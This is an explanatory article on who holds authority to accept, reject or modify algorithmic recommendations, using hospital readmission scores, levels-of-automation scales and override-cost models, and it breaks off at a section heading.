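# Decision authority and override in human-AI decision support: who may accept, reject or modify an algorithm's recommendation

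## What does it mean to have authority over an algorithm's recommendation?

Decision authority is the recognised right to decide whether someone follows, changes or sets aside an algorithm's recommendation. This right is at issue wherever a person uses a decision support system, which is software that provides a score, ranking, prediction or recommendation for a decision the person formally makes. Physicians see a risk score before they send a patient home, judges see one before they rule on bail, and welfare officers, recruiters and lenders work through lists that software has ranked. The reviewer is the person who receives the output and may accept, reject or modify it.

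Organisations that use decision-support algorithms commonly say that a human makes the final decision. The value of this assurance depends on details it leaves out: which human decides, what right they have to depart from the recommendation, and how much time and information they have to do so. Economists, engineers, lawyers and psychologists have each studied some of these issues, and they do not always mean the same thing by "authority" or "control".

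### From a score to a course of action

An algorithm's recommendation can take the form of a score or a colour. Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record...*, described a readmission score that Duke University's three hospitals in North Carolina introduced in November 2017. The software, made by the medical records company Epic, calculates each inpatient's risk of readmission on a scale from 0 to 100 and updates it every four hours. Staff see the number in their patient list, coloured green, yellow or red. Red begins at 21, a cut-off that reflects staffing as well as medical risk. The hospitals had estimated that they could give extra help to about a quarter of the patients they discharged, so they set the cut-off to pick out the top quarter. Between 22 and 25 percent of the patients in red were readmitted, compared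 with 10 to 12 percent of all patients.

Staff can often tell what to do from a risk band, but not from a number alone. At Vancouver General Hospital, the setting of *Mobile phone access and preferences among medical inpatients*, each patient is rated low, moderate or high risk before discharge, and a protocol ties follow-up to the rating. In *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a probability, a risk tier and a suggested nursing action together for a hospital in Taiwan, where the model has not yet guided any care. They meant the tiers for planning workload and did not validate them as thresholds for treatment. If the hospital adopts the model, they want the score to prompt a nurse's assessment, not determine who gets a service. That distinction is hard to maintain when the action is printed next to the score, so "recommendation"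 here covers any output that favours one option, including a bare score or ranking that implies one.

A reviewer can accept the recommendation, reject it, or modify it, for example by ordering a phone call where the protocol suggests a home visit. Rejecting or modifying it is an override. The reviewer may also ask for more information, pass the case up to someone senior, or stop using the system altogether. Each of these actions needs its own permission. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) notes that in research teams that include AI systems, someone may have the right to propose but not to approve, or to approve but not to stop the work, and that changing the rules about who approves also requires authority.

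Staff often abandon a system without any such authority. For *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*, Sperber, Haas and colleagues (2026) held workshops with staff at Duke's main hospital and found that use of the readmission score had generally declined. Training had lapsed, and case managers had learned for themselves which patients would be marked in red.

### One hospital, 1,000 patients

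A hypothetical hospital makes the distinctions easier to follow. It discharges 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will return within 30 days if they get only ordinary care. Software scores all 1,000 and marks 100 of them "high risk". Of the marked patients, 30 will return, as will 70 of the 900 unmarked patients. A marked patient is thus almost four times as likely to return as an unmarked one (30 percent against about 8), but most marked patients will not return, and the software misses most of those who will. These figures are rough but close to Duke's.

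Three people work with the score. A nurse sees it and also talks to the patient. A physician decides on follow-up care. A manager sets the cut-off, the number of follow-up places, and what staff must write down when they disagree with the score.

The physician can override in two directions, by withholding follow-up from a marked patient or by giving it to an unmarked one. Suppose she withholds it from 20 marked patients, 15 of whom would have stayed well. Her override rate, the share of recommendations she rejects or modifies, is 20 percent among marked patients. Her override precision, the share of overrides in which the recommendation was wrong, is 75 percent, only slightly better than the 70 percent or so she would get by picking 20 marked patients at random.

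### Right, ability, control and responsibility

When people say that the physician "is in charge" of follow-up care, they may mean any of four things. She has decision authority, which is the right to decide. She has the ability to decide well, because she knows enough about medicine and this patient. She has effective control, meaning that what happens to the patient depends on her judgement. Or she bears responsibility, and must answer for it if the patient collapses at home a week later.

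Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, treat control, ability, authority and responsibility as related terms with separate meanings. In a sound arrangement, people have authority only over decisions they are equipped to make, and are responsible only for decisions they have authority over. Workplaces often break this rule. A nurse may know that a patient lives alone and cannot manage her pills, and still have no say over follow-up. At Duke, a physician in Sperber and colleagues' workshops said that if case managers and residents (physicians in training) are the intended users of the score but not the main decision-makers, the exercise is "kind of futile". *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) frames the same problem as a question for any workplace: does the output go to the worker who does the task, with real authority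 to act on it, or to a supervisor?

People can also be responsible for decisions they have no authority over. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in three domains, found that some had to explain to customers a decision the system had made. Others worked under systems that directed their tasks, and one participant compared such a system to "a new manager". Clinicians in the study kept both the final decision and the accountability for it. A level of automation is a step on a scale of how much of a task the machine does and how much the person does, so it would not by itself show who has to explain a decision.

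The right to override is also worth little without override capability, which means having the information, time, skill, working controls and freedom from penalty needed to use that right. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that approval is substantive only if the person approving can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate. Otherwise, the checkpoint risks becoming a formality.

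### Formal and real authority

Even before decision software existed, people could hold the right to make a decision without controlling it. Economists' standard terms for this come from Aghion and Tirole (1997), *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board that they barely influence, and top executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

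Their model explains why a sensible manager would do this. A manager and a subordinate are choosing among projects, some of them harmful, and at first neither knows which is which. The subordinate finds out with probability *e*. The manager finds out with probability *E*, but a higher *E* costs her more effort, *g(E)*. If she knows, she picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If only he knows, she takes his proposal, because a project of her own choosing might be one of the harmful ones. His proposal is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far his favourite also serves her. Her expected payoff is:

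*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g(E)*

The middle term represents the subordinate's real authority. The manager has the formal right to overrule him at any time, and she does so when she is informed and disagrees. In the model, extra checking is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to her, and she stops when the burden of checking a little more reaches that value. Overload increases this burden, so she checks less and endorses more bad projects without meaning to. She also checks less thoroughly the sooner a decision must be made to be useful.

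The same model can describe a reviewer and a decision support system, with the reviewer as the manager and the system as the subordinate. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) was an early paper to suggest using the model for people and AI systems. A scoring system always has an output, so *e* is 1. If following it without checking gets the reviewer 90 percent of the value of the best choice, checking is worth 0.1*B*. If the system improves to 99 percent, checking is worth only 0.01*B*, so the reviewer has little reason to use her formal authority even though it hasn't changed.

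In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) modelled an organisation that gives the final say either to a human or to an AI system. They worried that people might "fall asleep at the wheel". Suppose the AI system finds the organisation's best option 40 percent of the time, and that option is worth half as much to the human as the human's own favourite. Under the simple cost function they use for illustration, the human then learns what the options are worth with probability 0.8 when the human has the final say and 0.6 when the AI system has it. If the system's success rate rises to 80 percent, these probabilities fall to 0.6 and 0.2. Giving the human the final say therefore preserves some effort, but effort still falls as the system improves. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a harsher version of the problem, in which a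 reviewer either accepts the advice or works out the case alone. Because working it out takes effort, a rational reviewer will sometimes accept the advice even when her own answer would be more likely to be right. These results come from models, not observations, but they show that people can rubber-stamp advice without being lazy or trusting it blindly.

The analogy between software and a subordinate has limits. A subordinate may push a project because it suits his career, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an artificial agent has no interests of its own. One source of harm is instead the gap between what people want and the objective they manage to specify. The Taiwanese model, for example, predicted any return to the same hospital within 30 days, because the records could not reliably separate planned returns from unplanned ones. A label for planned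 admissions or discharges accounted for 62.5 percent of the model's total variable importance, and 74 percent of the patients with that label came back. A physician trying to prevent avoidable returns would therefore see a "very high risk" group that probably included many patients whose returns were planned.

The reviewer may also lack information about the output, which may rest on inputs they never see or would have rejected. Epic does not permit Duke to publish the variables and weights behind its score, and a physical therapist in the Duke workshops wanted to know more about what contributed to the score.

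Saying that a system "has" real authority is therefore shorthand, because software has no intentions. It means that the system's output settles the result, and that output reflects people's choices about which outcome to predict, which data to use and where to set the cut-off.

Advice can also affect the reviewer's judgement directly, and psychologists have named the main ways this goes wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, or to miss what the system does not flag. A physician with this bias would order follow-up for every flagged patient and overlook a frail one who was not flagged. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. A physician with this aversion would reject the score in favour of a less accurate hunch. Anchoring is the tendency to keep a later estimate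 too close to a number seen first. A physician who reads "80" before opening the chart may settle on a higher risk than the chart alone would have suggested.

### What "a human decides" leaves open

The invented hospital could run its score in several ways, and in every one of them a physician makes the final decision.

It could show her the score as one item among others and leave follow-up to her. Or it could book follow-up automatically for every marked patient unless she writes down a reason to cancel it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) draws this contrast for workplaces in general, between recommendations that staff are free to question and defaults that they must justify overriding. On a busy afternoon, the second rule will probably result in follow-up for nearly all of the 100 marked patients, 30 of whom needed it.

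The manager could also reserve the follow-up places for marked patients. The physician could then withhold a place from a marked patient but could not give one to anyone else. Only 30 of the 100 people who will come back are marked, so she can help at most 30 of them, however good her judgement. She signs every decision, but the rule has already excluded the other 70.

The cut-off has a similar effect. If the manager raises it so that the software marks 50 patients instead of 100, 50 people are no longer marked, even though nobody has overridden anything. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, distinguishes prediction, evaluation, judgement and authorisation for this reason, and observes that a threshold can allocate practical decision rights without any change to the formal organisation chart.

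Managers also work within limits set by others. Duke's managers chose their own cut-offs, but they could not set different ones for different hospitals or departments. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) describes how the vendor of a commercial language model fixes the system's limits in training, the organisation configures what is left, and the user asks the questions. Park concludes that accountability separates from control, because managers stay responsible for decisions whose range an outside company has helped to set. His evidence concerns language models, not risk scores, but a hospital that uses a proprietary score is in much the same position.

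In *The autonomy paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026), technology executive Tony Bader says that when recruiters, credit officers and procurement directors sign off on a decision, the signature shows who was accountable but not who shaped the decision. Wilson, Swana and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop" on similar grounds in *Humanwashing* (2026). The loop was a fair description of remotely operated machines, whose sensors send signals to an operator, who sends instructions back. They see no such return path in most decision systems, and would rather ask who is involved, where they are in the process, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention makes any difference.

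In the invented hospital, those questions become specific. May the nurse add a patient to the follow-up list, or only tell the physician about her? May the physician give a follow-up place to a patient the software hasn't marked, and does she have the ten minutes it takes to find out who needs one? Who may change the cut-off, who may switch the software off, and which of them has to answer to the family of a patient the score missed?

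## What do levels-of-automation frameworks say about authority, and what do they leave out?

Engineers usually describe how a person and a machine share a decision by assigning a level of automation. Chirgwin (2026), in *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, objects that such levels classify tasks and neglect authority. The objection is partly right. The best-known scale does specify when a person may refuse or stop what a machine proposes, but it covers only one person and assumes that this person has the right to refuse.

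### Ten levels and four stages

The scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report by Sheridan and Verplank (1978). Teleoperators are machines that a person controls from a distance, in this case underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. Computers were just becoming able to do parts of the job. An operator could, for example, teach an arm to take a nut off a bolt and leave it to finish. Sheridan and Verplank list ten ways to divide a single decision between operator and computer, given here in shortened form.

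| Level | The computer's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a finished decision | Does everything up to that point |
| 2 | Helps work out the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Helps work out the options and suggests one | Need not follow the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | May or may not carry it out |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
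| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in time for the person to stop it | May stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Learns what happened |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | May ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and selects what to report | Learns what the computer reports |
| 10 | Selects whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | None |

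A single level of automation is a crude description of a job with several parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer using the model first considers how a given combination of levels affects the person's workload, alertness and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

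The degree of automation in a hospital's readmission scoring differs by stage. The software collects data from the patient's record and computes the risk without help from staff, so the first two stages are almost fully automated. The action stage is manual because somebody has to make the phone call or home visit. The level of automation at the decision stage depends on how the hospital uses the score. A score of 27 alone suggests no course of action, so it falls at or near the bottom of the ten-level scale. If a protocol links a red score to "arrange a follow-up call", the computer has selected an action that staff may or may not carry out, which is level 4. If the software books the call once somebody approves it, that is level 5. If it books the call unless somebody cancels in time, that is level 6.

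The 1978 scale puts a system that recommends an option at level 4 out of 10, but Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, put it one step short of full automation. They rate it this high because the system has analysed the case and selected an option before the person starts to think, which leaves the person to supervise. They put a system that sets out evidence for and against each option, without recommending one, at a middle level. This is a fair argument about design, not a measurement. The 1978 scale grades a recommendation by who acts on it and who may refuse it, while Holmberg and colleagues grade it by who did the thinking. On their scale, a physician's work can therefore become more automated even if she keeps all the rights she had before the software was introduced.

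### Approval, veto and silence

The ten-level scale covers authority mainly at levels 3 to 6. At levels 3 and 4, the person may ignore the computer's choice. At level 5, the computer acts only if the person approves, and at level 6, the person can veto the action. From level 7 up, the person can at most find out what the computer did.

The difference between approval and veto matters most when the reviewer does nothing. Suppose the physician at the invented hospital may refuse follow-up to any of the 100 marked patients under either rule, but has time to look at only 60, and the 40 she misses are typical of the group. At level 5 (approval), those 40 get no follow-up, and about 12 of them will return. At level 6 (veto), all 40 get it, including about 28 who would have stayed well without it.

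A level's label can hide what happens when the operator does not respond. *Designing by Degree* (Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) adapts an eight-level NASA scale for crews who supervise fleets of uncrewed boats. At its level 4, the automation proposes tasks and the operator selects one, but if the operator selects nothing within a set time, the automation carries out its own proposal. The paper classes this operator as "in the loop", its category for people who stay actively engaged. Its design for safety-critical actions includes a mode called "human-approved execution", in which the system acts after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out. An action could therefore count as human-approved even if the operator was distracted by another boat and never noticed it. On the 1978 scale, acting after explicit approval is level 5 and acting when the countdown runs out is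 level 6.

Later wording of the levels-of-automation scale also made the right to refuse less explicit. The 1978 version of level 3 states that the person "need not follow" the computer's suggestion. In the version that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, the computer at level 4 "suggests one alternative", and readers have to infer the right to refuse. That is harmless in designing a control room for one operator. But in a hospital or a benefits office, a protocol may require some staff to follow the suggestion, and the shorter wording does not distinguish them from staff who may refuse it.

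### Three hospitals at level 4

At level 4, the computer selects an action and "the human" may decline to carry it out. Three hospitals with the same software, screen and follow-up protocol can all fit this description while giving different people the authority to cancel a marked patient's follow-up. At the first, a nurse may cancel it on her own. At the second, only a physician may cancel it, though the nurse can tell the physician what she knows. At the third, a cancellation takes effect only when a manager approves it.

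Suppose the software marks a patient as high risk because he is due back next week for planned treatment. The nurse at the first hospital notices this and cancels the unnecessary call in a minute. At the second hospital she has to find a physician, and on a busy ward she may decide that preventing one wasted call isn't worth the search. At the third, the decision belongs to a manager who has never met the patient and may be thinking about the budget. If the manager hasn't answered by the time the patient leaves, and the hospital lets unanswered requests lapse, the call goes ahead. This is worse for ward staff than level 6, where they could have stopped the call themselves.

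One possible fix is to give each person a separate level. The nurse at the second hospital would then have a higher level of automation than the physician, because she cannot stop what the software selects. This works, but an analyst would first have to find out who has the right to refuse, which is what people hope to learn from the level.

Levels-of-automation frameworks also leave out the grounds for refusing. Two hospitals can be at the same level even if one accepts only clinical reasons for a cancellation and the other also lets staff cancel because they have run out of places. The level is also the same whether a hospital requires a written explanation or keeps no record.

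The most serious omission is that the four-stage model can record that the analysis is automated, but not how far the analysis narrows the decision that follows. If the invented hospital reserves its follow-up places for marked patients, the physician works at level 4 on those patients only. Nobody has to approve the exclusion of the other 900, and nobody on the ward can veto it. For the excluded patients, the arrangement looks more like level 7 or 8 because of a manager's rule, without any change to the software.

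### What the levels were for

For engineers working on undersea vehicles in 1978, authority was not in doubt because one operator sat at the controls. They had to decide which parts of the work to give to the computer. Engineers had been asking that question since at least 1951, when a committee of the US National Research Council listed what people and machines each do better, ahead of the design of a national air traffic control system. Parasuraman and colleagues likewise said their model was meant to give designers an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

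There is some evidence that levels of automation are useful for allocating tasks. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people work on a simulated control task and varied how the person and the computer divided the work of monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. While the automation worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out the chosen action. When the automation failed, people who had been left out of that stage recovered less well. Letting the computer select the option reduced workload but improved performance only slightly. A designer can use results like these to allocate tasks without deciding who has the right to make or override a decision.

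Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the levels are useful even for this. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they question whether the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces. They describe the model as having "questionable predictive value", and in the subtitle they consider discarding it altogether. If they are right, adding a column for authority to the scale would not solve the problem.

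People now use levels of automation to talk about authority, which limits this defence. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe the practice as common and add that designers often use the frameworks to assign responsibility in settings such as healthcare and military operations. They also note that some frameworks define a level by the system's decision authority, while others define it by task allocation or supervisory control. Levels of automation therefore do not leave authority out entirely. The better criticism is that an organisation can learn little about how it has divided rights among its staff from a level built to divide tasks between one operator and one machine.

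### Putting authority back

Aviation faced this problem early because a captain is responsible for the flight whatever the autopilot does. In *Aviation Automation* (1997), the NASA scientist Billings argued for human-centred automation, meaning automation designed to work cooperatively with human operators towards stated objectives. He treated automation as one of several resources available to the operator. His principles start from the premise that pilots are responsible for the safety of their flight. They must therefore remain in command of it, which requires them to be involved, informed and able to monitor the automation. He also warned that a line or two of source code may be enough to take away a pilot's authority while leaving the pilot responsible.

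Dekker, in *Human-centred automation for ATM* (air traffic management), recalls that Billings justified giving controllers the final authority because organisations will ultimately hold them responsible, and nobody can fairly be held responsible for something without full authority over it. This is a strong argument for matching authority to responsibility, but it doesn't determine which of the two to change. A hospital that holds a nurse responsible for readmissions could give her the right to allocate follow-up, or it could stop holding her responsible. The argument is also easier to apply in a cockpit, which has one captain, than in a hospital, where a nurse, a physician and a manager each control part of the result.

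In a 2012 paper on highly automated cars, Flemisch and colleagues proposed drawing the ability, authority, control and responsibility of driver and automation in a single diagram, which makes it easier to check whether authority matches responsibility. A designer can see, for instance, that the driver is responsible for a manoeuvre that only the automation controls. They also separated the authority to control something from the authority to change who controls it. At the third hospital above, the manager may hold both, since she approves cancellations and could also hand that power to the nurses. At the second hospital, the physician has the authority to control but probably not the authority to change who controls.

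More recent scales grade decision authority directly. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) describes any task that a person and an AI system share along eight dimensions, including decision-making authority. This dimension is separate from whether the AI system replaces the person's effort or adds to it, and it has 20 steps. In ten of them the human holds the decision rights and the AI system contributes, and in the other ten the roles are reversed.

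This scale places a person who must approve the AI system's decision, the usual meaning of "human in the loop", among the steps where the AI system holds the decision rights. It does the same with a person who can veto the decision. Doshi and Moore treat both as ways of involving someone other than the decision-maker. By this reasoning, an official who approves the top names on a ranked list may only be checking a decision made elsewhere, whatever her job title. The scale also includes the reverse, where a human decides but the AI system must approve or can veto the decision. Pharmacy software that blocks a doctor's prescription would be an example.

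An official who can add a name that the software ranked last has more than a veto, and a reviewer who may "modify" a recommendation usually has a similar power. Doshi and Moore's 20 steps do not cover that case well. Each step also concerns one human and one AI system, so the three hospitals fall on the same step, in which the system offers a single option to a human who holds the decision rights.

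Researchers who study AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by using software tools, have a practical reason to separate authority from ability, because an agent with too much permission can do damage by itself. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed systems that help keep online services running. They graded 22 systems built on language models by what each did in its developers' evaluation, rather than by what the developers intended it to do eventually. Fourteen were copilots, which give advice that a human judges and carries out. Six could investigate a fault but change nothing. Only two had authority to make changes, both within tight restrictions, and neither had been tested in a controlled comparison in live operation.

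This usefully corrects scales that treat more capable systems as more autonomous, since a system may be able to repair a fault without having permission to do so. Zhao and colleagues also ask what evidence would justify more permission, and they rank evaluations from an untested concept to a controlled comparison of real outcomes. But their grades describe what the software may do, so a readmission score would be graded as a copilot at all three hospitals.

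In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) starts by asking what must stay with people when AI models write software, defend it and test it for flaws. Ghanem's answer is authority over the specification, accountability, and the power to halt the system as a last resort. The framework still has five levels of autonomy, but the appropriate level in each case depends on how serious the consequences are, whether they can be reversed, how quickly somebody must act, how easily the result can be verified, and whether an adversary may interfere.

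Authority over the specification is the item on Ghanem's list most often hidden in advisory systems. For a readmission score, it includes the right to decide whether planned returns count as readmissions. The nurse and the physician work with the consequences of that choice every day, but neither would ordinarily have a say in it.

### The Human Authority Index

Chirgwin proposes measuring authority with a Human Authority Index. She treats authority as a property of the whole workplace that depends on the technology, the organisation and the people, and scores it on three dimensions. Decision clarity means people know their role, can understand what the system is doing and why, and know when they may override it or escalate a problem. Cognitive sustainability means they can keep up with the work over a shift and a career without losing their skills. Psychosocial safety means they feel they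 have real influence, find the work meaningful, and can raise concerns or report errors without fear of blame.

The case for a separate measure is reasonable. Chirgwin points out that an operator may understand a situation perfectly and still be unsure whether she is allowed to act. Neither a level of automation nor a test of her awareness would show that uncertainty.

Chirgwin illustrates the index with two hypothetical versions of a control room that oversees driverless trucks at a mine. In the low-scoring version, trucks stop or change route without explanation, each operator monitors more than 20 of them amid frequent false alarms, and nobody is sure when to intervene. In the high-scoring version, the screen gives the reason for each automated action and says whether the operator may observe, intervene or escalate. The mine has cut its alarm categories from 11 to 4 and promised not to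 blame anyone for intervening in good faith. Reports of near misses have risen by 34 percent, a figure that is also hypothetical.

In an appendix, Chirgwin turns the index into a questionnaire with 14 items and 100 points, and adds a fourth dimension, work design, which covers whether the designers built the system to support human authority. Each dimension is worth 25 points. The questionnaire allots 8 points to whether a human can meaningfully override the output by a documented and tested route, 7 to whether a named person owns the outcome and knows it, and 10 to operators' practised ability to step in when the system fails. The weights are adjustable, and she bases them on how serious a failure would be.

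Chirgwin derived the proposed index's dimensions from theory and industry experience, and she lists validating the questionnaire and testing its scores against safety outcomes as future work. She also writes that no existing framework combines the cognitive, organisational and psychosocial sides of authority in one measurable property. That may well be true of the combination, though Doshi and Moore had already made authority a separate, graded dimension.

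A more basic problem is that most of the items concern the ability to override, and the index adds them to items about the right to override. With the standard weights, a workplace where nobody can override the system and nobody owns the outcome loses only 15 points on those two items, so it would still score 85 out of 100 if it did well on everything else. In practice some other scores would fall too, since people who cannot override are unlikely to feel influential, but the formula does not require this.

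The individual answers are more informative than the total. Each of the three hospitals would give a different set of answers about who owns the decision, how staff escalate a problem and whether they can override the output, but adding up the answers could hide these differences. The first hospital, where nurses may cancel a call but are exhausted and poorly trained, might get the same score as the third, where rested and skilful nurses have to wait for a manager.

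## How can the rights to accept, reject and modify be divided?

To find out who controls its follow-up care, a hospital can name the person who holds each of eight rights: accepting the recommendation, rejecting it, modifying it within limits, modifying it freely, delaying the decision, escalating it, suspending the system, and changing the system's thresholds.

### Eight rights

Organisations usually give front-line staff the right to accept recommendations, because it seems harmless. Without a right to reject them too, staff have hardly any say in the decision. A nurse who may book a recommended call but not refuse it, for example, can only pass on the software's output.

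A right to reject a recommendation doesn't settle what happens instead. If the physician at the hypothetical hospital refuses a home visit, the patient gets ordinary care unless the physician may also choose something else. A right to modify within limits lets the physician choose from a list of alternatives, such as a phone call, but whoever wrote the list keeps part of the decision. A right to modify freely also lets her offer follow-up to a patient the software did not mark. She needs that right to correct the software's misses, but using it takes up follow-up places, so a manager has a reason to withhold it.

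A nurse who has the right to delay a decision can hold a discharge for an hour while she checks the patient's medicines. Without a deadline, a delay can become a rejection that nobody has to answer for. Escalation passes the case to someone with more rights, such as a specialist or a supervisor, but it helps little if that person doesn't respond.

Suspending the system or changing its thresholds affects every patient it scores, so organisations tend to give these rights to people higher in the hierarchy. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a radiology example in which a radiologist may correct the software's report on one scan, a governance committee may restrict the software to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead may suspend it for particular conditions and report the fault to the vendor. Users have more power in their example of automated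 insulin delivery, where people with diabetes may override a suggested dose or switch the automation off at any time. Clinicians still adjust the underlying settings, and the manufacturer can change the software through updates.

A correction to one case can also affect later cases if the system stores it. In *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) propose that an analyst's correction should pass a further human review before it enters the system's memory, to stop an attacker from planting false evidence there. A hospital that retrains its model on physicians' overrides would have a similar reason to separate the right to correct a case from the right to decide which corrections are used for training.

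### Who acts, who sets limits and who audits

Air traffic control shows how several people can hold different rights over the same advice. In the worked example by Gaube and colleagues, software predicts the paths of aircraft and recommends changes that would prevent a collision. Each front-line controller is responsible for one sector of airspace and may accept a recommendation, override it, adjust it, check it with a pilot or a colleague, disable a function when the risk is high, or escalate the problem to technical staff. Planning controllers coordinate traffic flow and the handover of aircraft between sectors. Supervisors watch several sectors, can merge or split them to even out the workload, and decide whether the system stays on. Compliance staff do not guide aircraft, but may demand evidence, order corrections, and suspend a system or a person.

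Controllers have almost no right to delay, because aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. That is a good reason to let them override without waiting for a supervisor. Gaube and colleagues list unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as a risk, and their own example is unclear about who may disable a malfunctioning system. It gives controllers that authority but elsewhere assigns decisions about deactivation to supervisors. To settle this, a rule could let a controller switch a function off in one sector and allow only a supervisor to switch it off everywhere.

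Ghanem divides human involvement in software security into three roles. The operator approves or performs individual actions. The supervisor sets and tunes the limits within which the machine may act alone, audits a sample of its actions, and can halt it. The accountable owner sets the policy behind those limits, accepts the remaining risk, and answers for the outcome. At the invented hospital, the physician is an operator, the manager who adjusts the cut-off is a supervisor, and the owner might be a medical director.

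This scheme still has one conflict of interest, because the supervisor who adjusts the limits also audits the results. A manager who raised the cut-off to save money would also check whether patients were harmed by it. The air traffic example reduces this conflict by keeping compliance staff separate from operations. A small hospital may not be able to afford a separate office, but it can at least have someone other than the manager draw and review the sample.

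### What disagreement costs

Two reviewers with the same right to override may use it very differently if one needs a click and the other needs a phone call. A simple model shows why. Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong. Correcting a wrong recommendation gains 1 unit, overriding a right one loses 1 unit, and the override takes effort worth *c* units. The physician overrides when

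*p* − (1 − *p*) > *c*, or 2*p* − 1 > *c*

In the earlier example, she would withhold follow-up from 20 marked patients, 15 of them correctly. Suppose she is 60 percent sure the recommendation is wrong in ten of these cases and 90 percent sure in the other ten, and her confidence is accurate. If overriding takes no effort, she overrides all 20 and gets 15 right and 5 wrong, a net gain of 10. If she must write a reason, at an effort of 0.3, she overrides only the ten cases she is surer about and gets 9 right and 1 wrong, a net gain of 8 before counting her effort. If she needs a colleague's approval, at an effort of 0.9, she overrides none of the recommendations.

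When the clinician has to give a reason for each override, the share of her overrides that are correct rises from 75 to 90 percent, but the patients as a group do slightly worse. The same rule would help them if her judgement in the doubtful cases were less reliable. The effort of giving a reason also varies with the time of day, so a rule that filters out weak objections on a quiet morning may filter out strong ones when the ward is full.

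Under **free override**, the reviewer may depart from the recommendation at will. Reviewers often do, sometimes for good reasons. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert that recommended blood pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease. Physicians overrode more than half of the alerts, most commonly because they planned to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. The recommendation was not necessarily wrong in those cases, and some of the overrides were delays rather than rejections.

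**Override with a stated reason** requires the reviewer to explain the disagreement before going on. The choice of reason codes affects what the organisation can learn. The requirement may do little to deter overrides. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested an alert against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Veeva's registry entry for the trial, *Warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs NSAID customized alert*, describes prescribers pausing to enter a "reason for override". Prescribers followed 25 percent of these alerts, against 28 percent of ordinary passive ones. The estimate is imprecise, so the requirement could have moderately increased how often prescribers followed the alert or substantially reduced it, but the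 result gives no sign that typing a reason changed what they prescribed.

A reviewer may need **a second person's approval to override** a recommendation. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* (2023) describes five Michigan hospitals that blocked certain tests for *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. Only the medical director of infection prevention or a designee could lift the block, after reviewing the case. Requiring approval brings in expertise that the first reviewer may lack, but it also adds delay and the awkwardness of asking. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, only a supervisor can overrule the county's child-welfare tool in the highest-risk cases. The EU's two-person rule for remote biometric identification applies to accepting a match instead of overriding one, and requires two people to confirm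 it before anyone acts.

A rule can allow **override in one direction only**, making disagreement free one way and impossible or difficult the other. If the physician may add patients to the follow-up list but not remove them, she can reach some of those the software missed, but all 70 needless follow-ups remain and each addition needs a new place. If the follow-up places are reserved for patients the software marked, she may remove patients but not add them. A one-way rule makes sense when one kind of error is much worse than the other, provided that someone has asked for whom it is worse.

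**A default can take effect if nobody acts**, so that silence counts as a decision. In *Diagnostic stewardship for Clostridioides difficile testing in an acute care hospital* (2023), infection specialists reviewed 3,395 test orders and found 429 that did not meet the clinical criteria. Of those, 217 were cancelled and 116 went ahead because the ordering clinician disagreed. The other 96 went ahead by default because the specialists could not reach that clinician. If the default had been to cancel, there would have been 313 cancellations.

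Some defaults still require a final signature, which makes them much weaker. The blood pressure alert came with an order already ticked, but physicians who placed an order that way signed it only about a third of the time. If unsigned orders had gone through automatically, many patients would have received a drug that their physician had decided against or was still considering.

### The alert that was too hard to override

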